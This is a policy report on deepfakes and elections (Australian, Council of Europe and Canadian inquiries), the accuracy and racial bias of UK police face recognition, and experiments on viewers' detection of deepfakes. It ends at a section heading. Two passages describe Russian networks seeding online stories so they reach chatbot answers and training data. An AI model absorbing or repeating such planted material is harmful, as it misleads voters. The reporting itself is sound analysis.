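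In *Dissenting report*, the two opposition Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, objected on grounds of free speech. They said they would welcome a review and did not oppose voluntary codes in principle, although they wanted to see how the American election went first. They strongly opposed only the recommendation that deepfake laws should fit with the government's planned rules on misinformation and truth in political advertising. They feared that "the cure will be worse than the disease". They considered the line between truth, opinion and falsehood subjective, and thought the public should draw it.

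Their objection is stronger against truth-in-advertising laws than against a narrow ban on deepfakes, because it is partly a matter of opinion whether a tax policy will hurt families, while it is usually a matter of fact whether the prime minister spoke the words in a recording. Satire is harder, because everyone may know the recording is fake and still disagree about whether it is fair.

### What happened at the Australian election

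The Australian Government (2026) replied in April 2026, almost a year after the 2025 election, and addressed the recommendations by theme rather than one by one. It pointed to a bill it had introduced in 2024 against misleading electoral communications, and promised to consider further changes once another committee had finished reviewing the 2025 election.

The reply also said that the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, which monitors federal campaigns, had concluded that AI did not interfere with the delivery of the election and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. This is the closest thing to a test of the committee's warning. But the government reported it in one sentence, without the evidence or method, and the conclusion does not address whether a deepfake changed anyone's vote.

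The Senate committee was right to expect interference, as there was at least one foreign attempt using AI. Devon Whittle told the inquiry into the 2025 election that Russia had spread material about Australia across the internet to influence the answers of AI chatbots. According to AAP's *Poisoned chatbots, foreign actors could taint election*, this did not seem to have had a direct effect, though Whittle thought it could become a problem in future.

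Since then, parties have openly used deepfakes in Australian state politics. The Point's opinion article *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) describes how both main parties in Victoria published AI-made advertisements mocking their opponents. These makers were easy to identify, unlike the covert foreign agents Home Affairs had warned about. The committee, however, had included parties and candidates among the possible culprits.

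The federal committee reviewing the 2025 election put off generative AI until a final report due in November 2026, according to The Southern Wire's *An assault on democracy according to inquiry* (2026). A separate Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the opposition had proposed, had issued its final report by 25 November. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called its recommendations a solid start, if implemented.

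### The Council of Europe's wider warning

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Members of national parliaments sit in its Parliamentary Assembly, whose resolutions advise governments but do not bind them. The Assembly's Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy published a report on AI by the Italian legislator Deborah Bergamini on 2 June 2026.

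Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, describes how governments can use personal data to watch people through public cameras, as in China, which has a chilling effect on activists. Forgers can use the same kind of data to clone a person's face or voice. Networks of fake accounts then spread the result, and social media algorithms promote it because divisive content keeps people on the platform and earns money. Corrections cost more and take longer. Campaigners can also use personal data to work out what will persuade each voter. People who encounter enough of this may stop believing any source.

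This explanation covers both facial recognition and deepfakes, but the two are only loosely connected. British police watchlists rely on custody photographs, while forgers can use a politician's public speeches. Stricter rules on collecting personal data would therefore do little to prevent a deepfake of a prime minister.

Bergamini also describes a slower danger, which is that false stories online may influence what chatbots tell voters. In February 2024 the French authorities identified a Russian network, Portal Kombat, that publishes thousands of such stories. AI developers train their models on text from the internet, so some of the stories may end up in the training data. Whittle later described the same tactic in Australia.

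The report's evidence about elections is serious, but most of it does not concern deepfakes. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election because of digital manipulation, reportedly on TikTok and probably by a foreign power, but Bergamini does not say that deepfakes were responsible. In Moldova, the report says, Russia spent the equivalent of more than 1% of the country's GDP on disinformation before the 2025 parliamentary election, but this figure does not measure the effect of the disinformation. A study in Canada and the United States found that conversations with chatbots could persuade people to change how they intended to vote, but it did not test fake recordings.

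Bergamini also cites the World Economic Forum, which ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's second most severe short-term risk. That ranking is evidence of what people fear. Bergamini then asked ChatGPT whether it was a threat to democracy, and it replied that people could misuse AI to spread misinformation. Bergamini acknowledges that such answers depend on the chatbot's training material and design, which is a good reason not to count this one as evidence.

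The report's clearest example of harm from deepfakes is the sexually explicit images of women that people made with Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X. These images hurt identifiable victims. The report contains no measurement of a deepfake's effect on votes.

The choice of witnesses may have shaped the report. The committee heard six people at three hearings in 2025. Four worked for the technology companies Palantir, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the others were an academic and a lawyer from a non-profit group. One of the OpenAI witnesses, Ben Nimmo, investigates threats for the company and was well placed to describe how people misuse its tools. But the committee heard no election official who could describe what had happened at the polls.

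The draft resolution called on governments to act against deepfakes, for example by making fact-checking, debunking and watermarking compulsory on social media platforms. This was tougher than anything the Australian senators had agreed to, and it is hard to reconcile with Bergamini's own account, which describes debunking as slow, costly and often ineffective. The draft also did not specify who would decide what is true, a role the Australian electoral commissioner had refused.

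Much of the rest of the draft had little to do with deepfakes. The committee wanted governments to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, compensate victims, teach people about AI and consider a moratorium on AI that surpasses human abilities. It also asked them to remove barriers to innovation and encourage more tolerance of "controlled risk-taking".

The committee unanimously adopted the draft resolution on 20 May, according to a note in Bergamini's report. The full Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed it on 24 June by 91 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to its *Vote on Resolution*.

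The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's final text, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), kept the committee's wording on deepfakes and added that governments should leave no gap between their rules for AI and their rules for online platforms. The text names no specific tools, but this point applies to ones like Grok, because when a social network has its own image generator, one company may both make a deepfake and distribute it.

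The EU's European Parliament was more divided. Its committee on the European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections and public debate from interference, adopted a report on 23 June by 20 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions. The report proposed a resilience centre, which is a security measure, like much of the Council of Europe's resolution.

### Free speech and the security argument

In the debate about police cameras, people who invoked human rights mostly wanted to restrict the technology. With deepfakes, people can invoke rights to argue for or against restriction. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can claim a violation of her privacy and dignity, while someone who makes a satirical video of a minister can claim freedom of expression.

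A law meant to protect democracy from deepfakes could also give a government a way to silence its critics, and Australian witnesses took this risk seriously. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted watermarks on AI-generated content "as a priority", but Lorraine Finlay, the human rights commissioner, also asked for precise legal definitions and enough openness for citizens to see how any new law was working. Researchers at the University of New South Wales warned the senators that the response to online misinformation in India had given the executive more power and led to more censorship of the media.

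British police wanted to use live facial recognition and defended it, while Australia's electoral commission wanted better tools against falsehoods about where and how to vote but did not want to judge political content. The commission's reluctance is an argument against a broad ban on misleading political material. It is a weaker argument against a rule that covers only fabricated recordings, which a court could enforce if the commission would not.

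Both Bergamini and the Australian senators had examples of sexual deepfakes, which do harm whether or not anyone believes them. Neither committee had evidence that deepfakes had changed votes, disrupted voting or damaged trust in a result, yet most of their deepfake recommendations addressed disinformation and elections.

### Parliaments as targets, and the inquiries still open

Official recordings of parliament are convenient material for forgers because they show members from familiar angles, in good light and with clear sound, and viewers have reason to trust them. A forger could replace a few sentences of a real speech and leave everything else unchanged. *Chamberfakes*, a study commissioned by the Scottish Parliament, treats parliamentary video as a target and proposes a procedure for responding to fakes. Parliaments keep the original recording and can publish it beside the fake, a defence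 that most victims lack, including a politician accused of saying something in a private telephone call.

The Irish parliament's joint committee on AI published its first interim report on 16 December 2025, with 85 recommendations that include measures on the bodies that should govern AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. The Council of Europe's Assembly later encouraged other parliaments to consider dedicated AI committees.

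In Canada, a House of Commons committee is studying AI and democratic institutions. On 3 November 2026 the chief electoral officer told its members that early discussions had focused on deepfakes, but that AI's effects on the information voters receive went "much deeper". The greatest concern, according to Elections Canada's *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), was that voters may not know who produced a message, why they are receiving it or which sources a chatbot used for its answer.

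The officer wanted labels on synthetic content in electoral communications, and wanted chatbots to direct people to official sources when asked how to vote. Canadian law requires only election advertising to state its source, and the officer thought the rule should also cover other messages from parties, candidates and campaign groups. These proposals would help voters even if deepfakes turned out to persuade very few people, and they don't require an official to decide whether a political claim is true. Labelling has the same weakness here as in the Australian inquiry, because a forger who wants to deceive voters has no reason to add an honest label. The officer presented the danger as a professional judgement and did not cite a Canadian election that AI had disrupted.

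Parliamentary inquiries into deepfakes are also still open in India and in the British House of Commons.

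## Laboratory tests of face recognition

Face recognition software can miss somebody who is on the watchlist or raise an alert for somebody who isn't, and people who argue about its accuracy often mean different errors. Laboratories measure the two separately. The true-positive identification rate is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags. The false-positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly flags. Campaigners tend to quote a third figure, the share of alerts that are wrong, which also depends on how many watchlisted people walk past.

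To measure either rate, testers must know who is in front of the camera. They can't use an ordinary crowd, because a passer-by who resembles a wanted man might be him. Testers therefore recruit people, put their photographs on the watchlist and count how often the system finds them. Then they remove the photographs and count how often it wrongly matches the same people to somebody else.

Both rates depend on the match threshold. Similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a match, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each developer has its own scale, so the police cannot use a threshold that works well for one product to set the threshold for another.

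### The 2023 test of the police's live system

In July and August 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, sent 405 people past police cameras at four deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply acting extras, and some were police cadets. They made about 4,000 walks in all and had to scan a barcoded badge after each one. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) replayed the footage through NeoFace V4, the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were then using.

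False alerts are so rare that a test with an ordinary watchlist might have produced none. Mansfield used about 178,000 custody photographs, far more than the police had ever loaded for a live deployment. The photographs showed roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of Asian, Black and White people. As long as false alerts remain rare, their rate rises roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so dividing the measured rate by 17.8 gives an estimate for a list of 10,000.

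At the default threshold of 0.60, the system found 89% of the people it was looking for. It would wrongly flag about 1 person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, or 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At 0.64 it raised no false alerts, even against the full 178,000 photographs, but found only 79% of the people on the list. At 0.56 it found 94%, but would wrongly flag an estimated 1 person in 1,500 with a watchlist of 10,000.

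The system found 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black participants. It did worst with Black women, at 83%, against 90% for everyone else. Mansfield classed this gap as not statistically significant because a gap that large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, just above the conventional cut-off of 5%. The test included only 60 Black women, so the result is weak evidence that the system works equally well for them. Age made a clearer difference, although the youngest participants mostly came on the most crowded day, when taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones.

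At a threshold of 0.60, seven participants set off false alerts. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was White, although White people made 45% of the walks. Seven people were too few for the difference to be statistically significant. At 0.56, 33 participants set off false alerts, of whom 22 were Black, and that imbalance was significant. Most likely, the software is worse at telling some groups' faces apart at every threshold, but a high threshold makes the resulting mistakes too rare to measure. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above.

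The police and campaigners drew opposite conclusions from these results. According to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*, the Metropolitan Police said the study had found no statistically significant bias, which others disputed. Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that the police could use settings to mitigate. The campaigners' description is closer to the data, at least on race, though the settings matter a great deal to the people being scanned.

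### Newer live software

The laboratory kept the footage and has since used it to test other products. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Corsight's software found 89% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, a setting some police deployments have used. With a list of 18,000 photographs, it would wrongly flag about 1 person in 5,700. This is slightly better than NeoFace's result in 2022, because the list is nearly twice as long as the one used for NeoFace.

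There were only seven false alerts at that threshold, and three people caused them. The published rates imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven, on about half of her ten walks. The risk therefore varies widely between people, despite the average of 1 in 5,700. Most people will never set off a false alert, but someone who closely resembles a person on the list may do so repeatedly.

At a threshold of 50, the differences between groups became statistically significant. The system's fairness also depended partly on the number of photographs in the list. With 18,000 photographs, Black women had an estimated false-positive rate of about 1 in 375, well above the 1 in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests as a maximum in most situations. With 1,800, their rate fell to about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at the same threshold.

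Corsight's software did less well in a separate test in Essex. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment, and the system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was also significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. Essex Police suspended its deployments and later said an updated algorithm had corrected the problem.

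In the Cambridge study, Black people on the watchlist were more likely to be correctly identified than White people on it, which is unfair in a different way from stopping the wrong person. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) concluded that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. That fits the National Physical Laboratory's results at a threshold of 55, but not at 50 and below.

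### Why an accurate system can raise many wrong alerts

Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on the watchlist. A system that finds 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everybody else raises 18 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. About 36% of its alerts are therefore wrong, despite the low error rate, because nearly everyone it scans is not on the watchlist.

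The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (W × T) ÷ (W × T + (N − W) × F)

N is the number of faces scanned, W is the number of those faces belonging to people on the watchlist, T is the true-positive rate, and F is the false-positive rate. If 2 wanted people had walked past instead of 20, the share would have dropped to 15% with the same software.

The next table shows the formula's results for the same crowd, using the rates the National Physical Laboratory measured or estimated for Corsight's software. Every case assumes that 20 people on the watchlist pass the camera.

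| Threshold | Wanted people found, out of 20 | False alerts with 18,000 photographs | Share of alerts right | False alerts with 1,800 photographs | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 19 | 120 | 13% | 12 | 61% |
| 50 | 18 | 53 | 26% | 5 | 78% |
| 55 | 18 | 18 | 50% | 2 | 91% |
| 60 | 17 | 5 | 78% | under 1 | over 94% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 means missing one or two more wanted people but avoids about 115 false alerts with the longer list. These figures make a low threshold hard to defend, unless the police would accept a great many mistaken stops to find the missed person.

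A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, but it also adds people to catch. If the police double the list and twice as many wanted people walk past, correct and false alerts both roughly double, and the share of alerts that are correct stays about the same. That share falls when the police add people who are unlikely to be in the area. A short list of people believed to be nearby therefore gives a higher share of correct alerts than a long list of everyone the force would like to find, even with the same algorithm.

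The formula also helps to assess the warnings of 2019. Mansfield reports that earlier versions of NeoFace found about 72% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000 others, with lists of 2,000 to 4,000. The police probably had software of similar accuracy when the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a halt. In the example crowd, this software would raise 14 correct alerts and 100 false ones. Only about 13% would be right, so people had good reason to say then that most alerts were wrong.

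With the NeoFace rates from the 2022 test and a list of 10,000, the share rises to about 52%. Allowing for the longer list, the newer version raised between 15 and 30 times fewer false alerts per photograph, though the two sets of results came from different streets and crowds. *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023), by critics at Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, welcomed the tests and acknowledged the gain in accuracy but asked for more oversight. The old claim about error is out of date for current software at sensible thresholds. Concern about racial bias holds up better, because the differences between groups return whenever the threshold drops far enough.

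### The bias in the police's retrospective searches

On 4 December 2025 the Home Office disclosed that the Police National Database's face recognition software was biased. It said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly in its results. Police use the software to run around 25,000 retrospective searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

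The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined face recognition software made by Cognitec, using photographs of participants and a database of about 180,000 images. When the right person was in the database, the software nearly always ranked them first. When the right person was absent, the software should have returned nobody, but at a threshold of 0.8 it returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a threshold of 0.7, almost three-quarters of the searches for Black women produced a false match.

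The Home Office says the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting the police use. The laboratory found a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences are large.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut the false-positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, and reduced correct matches overall only from 99.0% to 97.4%. But according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces had successfully lobbied against a change of this kind because it produced fewer potential suspects, and the bias had been known about for more than a year. Their complaint may have had some basis, since even correct matches score lower when an image is blurred or badly lit, and a stricter threshold would discard more of them. The forces still chose to accept more false matches, which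 fell mainly on particular groups.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had not been told. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

These figures do not show that live cameras make the same mistakes at the same rates. The live systems tested in 2023 and 2026 used different companies' software, different thresholds and much shorter lists. A wrong retrospective match also affects somebody whose custody photograph the police already hold, rather than a passer-by. Investigators have time to examine retrospective results, while a live alert may lead an officer to approach somebody within seconds.

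The National Physical Laboratory's percentages also do not translate directly into real investigations, because the test database had equal numbers from each group and the real one does not. The laboratory calculated that if the people being searched for matched the mix of people the police arrest, White men would make up 29% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.7, and Black women 9%. It points out that who the police search for can affect the results more than the algorithm's bias does. But Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests in that calculation, so their share of the wrong matches would still be far larger than their share of arrests.

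Part of the problem was old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office chose to replace it with another company's algorithm. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. At a much stricter setting, it found 95% of Black men but only 90% of Black women. Lord Alton's question to the policing minister, whether the police must use the settings that avoid bias, therefore applies to the replacement too.

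### The American tests

NIST tests algorithms on much larger collections. In July 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). By August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was reporting first place in NIST's searches of police photographs, including one against 12 million identities. It also said it had cut its errors in a test that compares visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. IDEMIA is a vendor advertising its own results, and a first place does not show how many mistakes its software made, but the claims fit the long improvement that NIST has recorded.

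These tests mostly use photographs of people who are facing a camera and know it is there, which makes recognition easier. In the British tests in 2022, NeoFace V4 identified every participant correctly from still photographs but missed 11% of their walks down the street. An older NIST study, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, came closer to police use, with footage of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras.

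NIST's *FRTE Demographics* helps explain the racial differences. It reports that misses depend heavily on picture quality, so bad lighting for dark skin or a camera set too high for short people can cause them, and better photography can fix that. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, mainly because some faces are similar, and the developer may have trained the software on too few people from a particular group for it to learn the distinctions.

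The gap varies widely between products. In one of NIST's examples, the false-positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, while in another, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women. The test database contained over three times as many East Asian as East European women, which gave the software more chances to err, but that accounts for only a small part of a 200-fold difference. Because the makeup of a database affects the error rates, NIST cautions against applying its rates to other databases. A police force has to test the product it uses with a watchlist like its own, since general claims that face recognition is biased, or no longer is, can't settle how that product will perform.

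### What accuracy tests leave out

Several conditions in the British tests favoured the software. All five days were bright and sunny. Participants were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and their watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the footage. A real custody photograph may be years old, and NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors in its own searches to ageing, facial injuries and poor images. Mansfield also left out about 2,000 custody photographs that the software could not process at its normal settings, and noted that poor watchlist images tend to cause false alerts. Police may well want to put a poor image on a watchlist if it is the only one they have of a dangerous person. Performance on real streets has to be judged from police deployment records.

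All the National Physical Laboratory's tests rely on the same 400 or so people, filmed in 2022. This makes it easier to compare products, but if those people are unrepresentative, every result is affected. The two dozen participants of mixed or other ethnicity were too few to analyse as a group.

The laboratory deliberately tested the algorithm without the officers who check each match, so the results do not measure whether officers would catch the software's mistakes or trust it too much. Participants at a workshop described in the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) heard about a way of assessing intrusion that considers human checks and data handling as well as the algorithm.

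Some objections would remain even if accuracy improved. Dadge, in *Facial recognition policing*, argues that accuracy is one issue among many, including the role of private companies and the way the police run their operations. In the example crowd, a perfect system would find all 20 wanted people and flag nobody else, but it would still scan 99,980 people the police were not looking for. Whether that is proportionate depends on what the 20 are wanted for and whether officers could have found them some other way.

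## Experiments on how deepfakes affect viewers

Psychologists and political scientists have gathered evidence that the committees examining deepfakes lacked. They have tested whether viewers can spot a fake, whether a fake hurts a politician more than an ordinary lie would, and whether fakes make people doubt things that are true. But much of the data comes from 2020 to 2022, when fakes were cruder, so it can't establish how fakes made with 2026 generators affect viewers.

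### Spotting a fake

If half the clips in a test are fake, somebody who guesses will be right half the time. On average, people do little better. *As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. The plausible range was 49% to 62%, so the result is consistent with guessing. Accuracy was 57% for video, 62% for audio and 53% for still images, but there were too few audio experiments for the ranking to mean much. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), combined 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which was statistically distinguishable from chance. An advantage that small would be of little use to a voter judging a suspicious picture.

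Diel's papers all predate the current video generators. In the best test of the newer ones, Shykula and colleagues showed their generated speeches and interviews to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Each volunteer judged 30 silent five-second clips per session, half of them fake. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes shown in the same sessions from two other collections, which rely more on swapped or animated faces. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three collections, so the new fakes were probably more convincing.

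The volunteers were better at telling fake clips from real ones than the 52.6% suggests. They called 24% of the real clips fake, so they were more than twice as likely to call a clip fake when it was fake as when it was real. Someone guessing would have called both kinds fake equally often. Averaged over real and fake clips, the volunteers were right about 64% of the time.

When the open model LTX 2.3 animated a still frame from a real video, viewers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real footage fake. At the other extreme, they caught roughly three-quarters of the clips from two commercial generators, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6. Across the three open models, they caught about 35% of the clips that started from a real still frame and 47% of those that started from a written description. Starting from a real frame, the method best suited to faking a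 particular politician, therefore seems to produce fakes that are harder to spot.

The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so they lacked most of what a voter would use to judge a video, such as the politician's voice and whether the words sound like something that politician would say. But the volunteers also had advantages, since they were technically minded and were told to look for fakes.

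People did somewhat better in other recent tests. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 from generators that included Google's Veo 3, and the participants were right 60% of the time. The clips showed historical footage, films and natural scenery, and viewers often took the scenery for AI. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each and scored 75.3%, though they had more trouble with subtle edits to part of a picture than with obvious changes of style. Altering one detail of an official recording would be a subtle edit of this kind. The difference between the two scores is probably due as much to which fakes the researchers chose as to who was watching.

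Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports 780 judgements in which participants correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes but were equally confident about both.

Viewers can recognise a deepfake by its content even when the picture looks real. In autumn 2020 Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, asked Americans to sort real news clips from deepfakes made with the technology of the time. An account by Lucas's university, WashU, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, gives the highest and lowest detection rates. When a fake Donald Trump announced his resignation, 89% of viewers identified the clip as fake, compared with 21% when a fake Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. So forgers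 face a trade-off, because the fakes that would cause the biggest scandal are also the easiest to doubt.

These experiments all asked people to look for fakes, which people rarely do while scrolling on a phone. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment with older fakes that did not at first tell participants to look for them. People who had watched only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something odd as people whose set included a deepfake. When the researchers then asked participants to pick the fake out of five videos, 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

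Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports an even lower figure, with 15–19% of American voters in its experiment correctly identifying deepfakes made with publicly available tools. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with the technology did no better than those who had never encountered it.

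The evidence therefore supports the warning that the Australian National University's Tech Policy Design Centre gave senators, that voters might lose the ability to tell what is real. The senators' hope that education would help has weaker support. In Diel's analysis, techniques such as training with feedback and help from AI tools raised accuracy to about 65%, but these were laboratory results, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

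### Whether a fake does more damage than a lie in print

The earliest large experiment found that deepfakes weren't unusually persuasive, which would make failing to spot one matter less. Barari and colleagues showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a news feed like Facebook's. Some of the feeds contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination. A professional actor and companies in the industry helped make the deepfake version. It convinced 42% of viewers that the scandal was real, compared with 44% for an audio recording and 42% for text. The video made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly more so than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

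Four in ten people believed something that never happened, which is hardly reassuring. But the experiment undermines the idea that video has a special power to deceive, because the fake video deceived no more people than the text did. The video was made with 2020 technology, and a better fake might have deceived more.

Five years later, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make fake scandals about Irish politicians with easily available online tools, then tested them on 443 people. In some cases the fakes reduced people's stated intention to vote for the target by up to 20%, but video still had no consistent advantage over plain text. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the stories about Simon Harris, now deputy prime minister, reduced his support, while those about the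 opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald did not affect voting intentions.

The deepfakes had their strongest effect on memory. After reading the fake story as text, 6% of participants said they remembered the event, compared with 14% of those who got it as deepfake audio or video and 25% of those who got a more polished version that the student made with a paid service. If this difference holds up in larger samples, it is a reason to expect the sceptical 2020 result to become less reliable over time. However, over three-quarters of participants identified the fake stories when the researchers asked them directly.

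Even viewers who don't believe a deepfake may think less of its target. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that Michael Hameleers and colleagues tested this in 2021 with over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Some Americans watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants watched one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an anti-immigrant speech. Others saw genuine addresses by the same politicians.

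Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still dropped. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, who had more goodwill to lose. The fakes won nobody over to the rioters' cause. Opinions had mostly recovered by the end of the week.

The experiment compared an outrageous fake with an unremarkable real speech, so it can't separate the effect of video from the effect of associating somebody with an outrageous opinion. A written smear might have had the same effect. Another experiment, with 1,187 people in the same two countries, suggests that forgers face a trade-off here too. A plausible fake of a Democratic politician was more credible than an implausible one, but the implausible one did more harm to the politician's standing.

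That may help to explain why sexual deepfakes are politically damaging as well as abusive. In an American experiment, 1,904 people scrolled through an imitation social media feed that contained either an explicit AI-made image of a fictitious politician or a more ordinary picture. Those who saw the explicit image rated the politician as less competent and trustworthy, and fewer of them said they would vote for the person. These results give Deakin Law School's argument about women in politics the experimental support it lacked. However, because the politicians were invented, participants had no record to weigh against the image.

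A newer result on persuasion in general points the other way. Utah Valley University reports that deepfakes changed voters' opinions on a policy issue as much as authentic videos did. The researchers invented the issue so that nobody would have a prior opinion, which makes people easier to persuade than they would be on abortion or tax. The announcement gives no sample size, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference between two kinds of video, so "no significant difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the fake and real videos made the same argument, one should expect them to be roughly equally persuasive.

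These experiments weaken the case for treating deepfakes as a uniquely dangerous kind of falsehood. David Shoebridge's proposed ban on deepfakes during election periods would have left it legal to invent a scandal in a written post, which might have misled nearly as many voters as a deepfake of the same scandal. The ban could still have served a purpose, because faking a candidate's words wrongs the candidate even if voters don't believe the fake.

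The evidence supports Andrew Ray's warning about early voting. If the harm to a politician fades within a week, a fake released months before an election should matter little, but one released after voting has begun could reach some people just before they vote.

### When viewers know it is fake

Committees and electoral officials in Australia, Europe and Canada have high hopes for labels and watermarks. But a label protects voters only if they discount what they have seen, and they discount it only partly.

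*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The first two, in 2022 and 2023, used a face-swap video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. The third, in September 2024, used a fully generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The researchers also filmed real versions with actors reading the same scripts. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake".

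The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited what the video showed.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

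Without a warning, the fakes were about as convincing as the real confessions. The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect on the researchers' seven-point scale of guilt, but around half of the viewers still relied on the fake. When slot-machine noise drowned out the official's admission, only about 10% of viewers thought the video showed he was guilty.

Some participants didn't believe the warning, but about half of those who did believe that the video was fake still used it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that, because the official never existed, participants may have treated the whole thing as a story and the video as part of the plot, as film audiences do when they decide that a character is a murderer. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people in each condition of the last two experiments. Viewers knew nothing else about the official,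 while voters usually know something about a candidate.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment that used a deepfake of a witness accusing somebody of a crime. A warning about the deepfake was no more effective when the researchers also undermined the witness's credibility.

Correcting a deepfake afterwards has a similar weakness. In Hameleers's experiments, Petrova writes, a point-by-point fact-check made people less likely to believe the video but did nothing to restore the politician's reputation. Advice beforehand on how to recognise false news had almost no effect. The fact-check result counts against the Council of Europe's call for compulsory debunking, at least if the aim is to repair a reputation. Labels work better because they do reduce the harm, but a legislature that relied on them alone would leave a good part of it in place.

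### Doubting what is true

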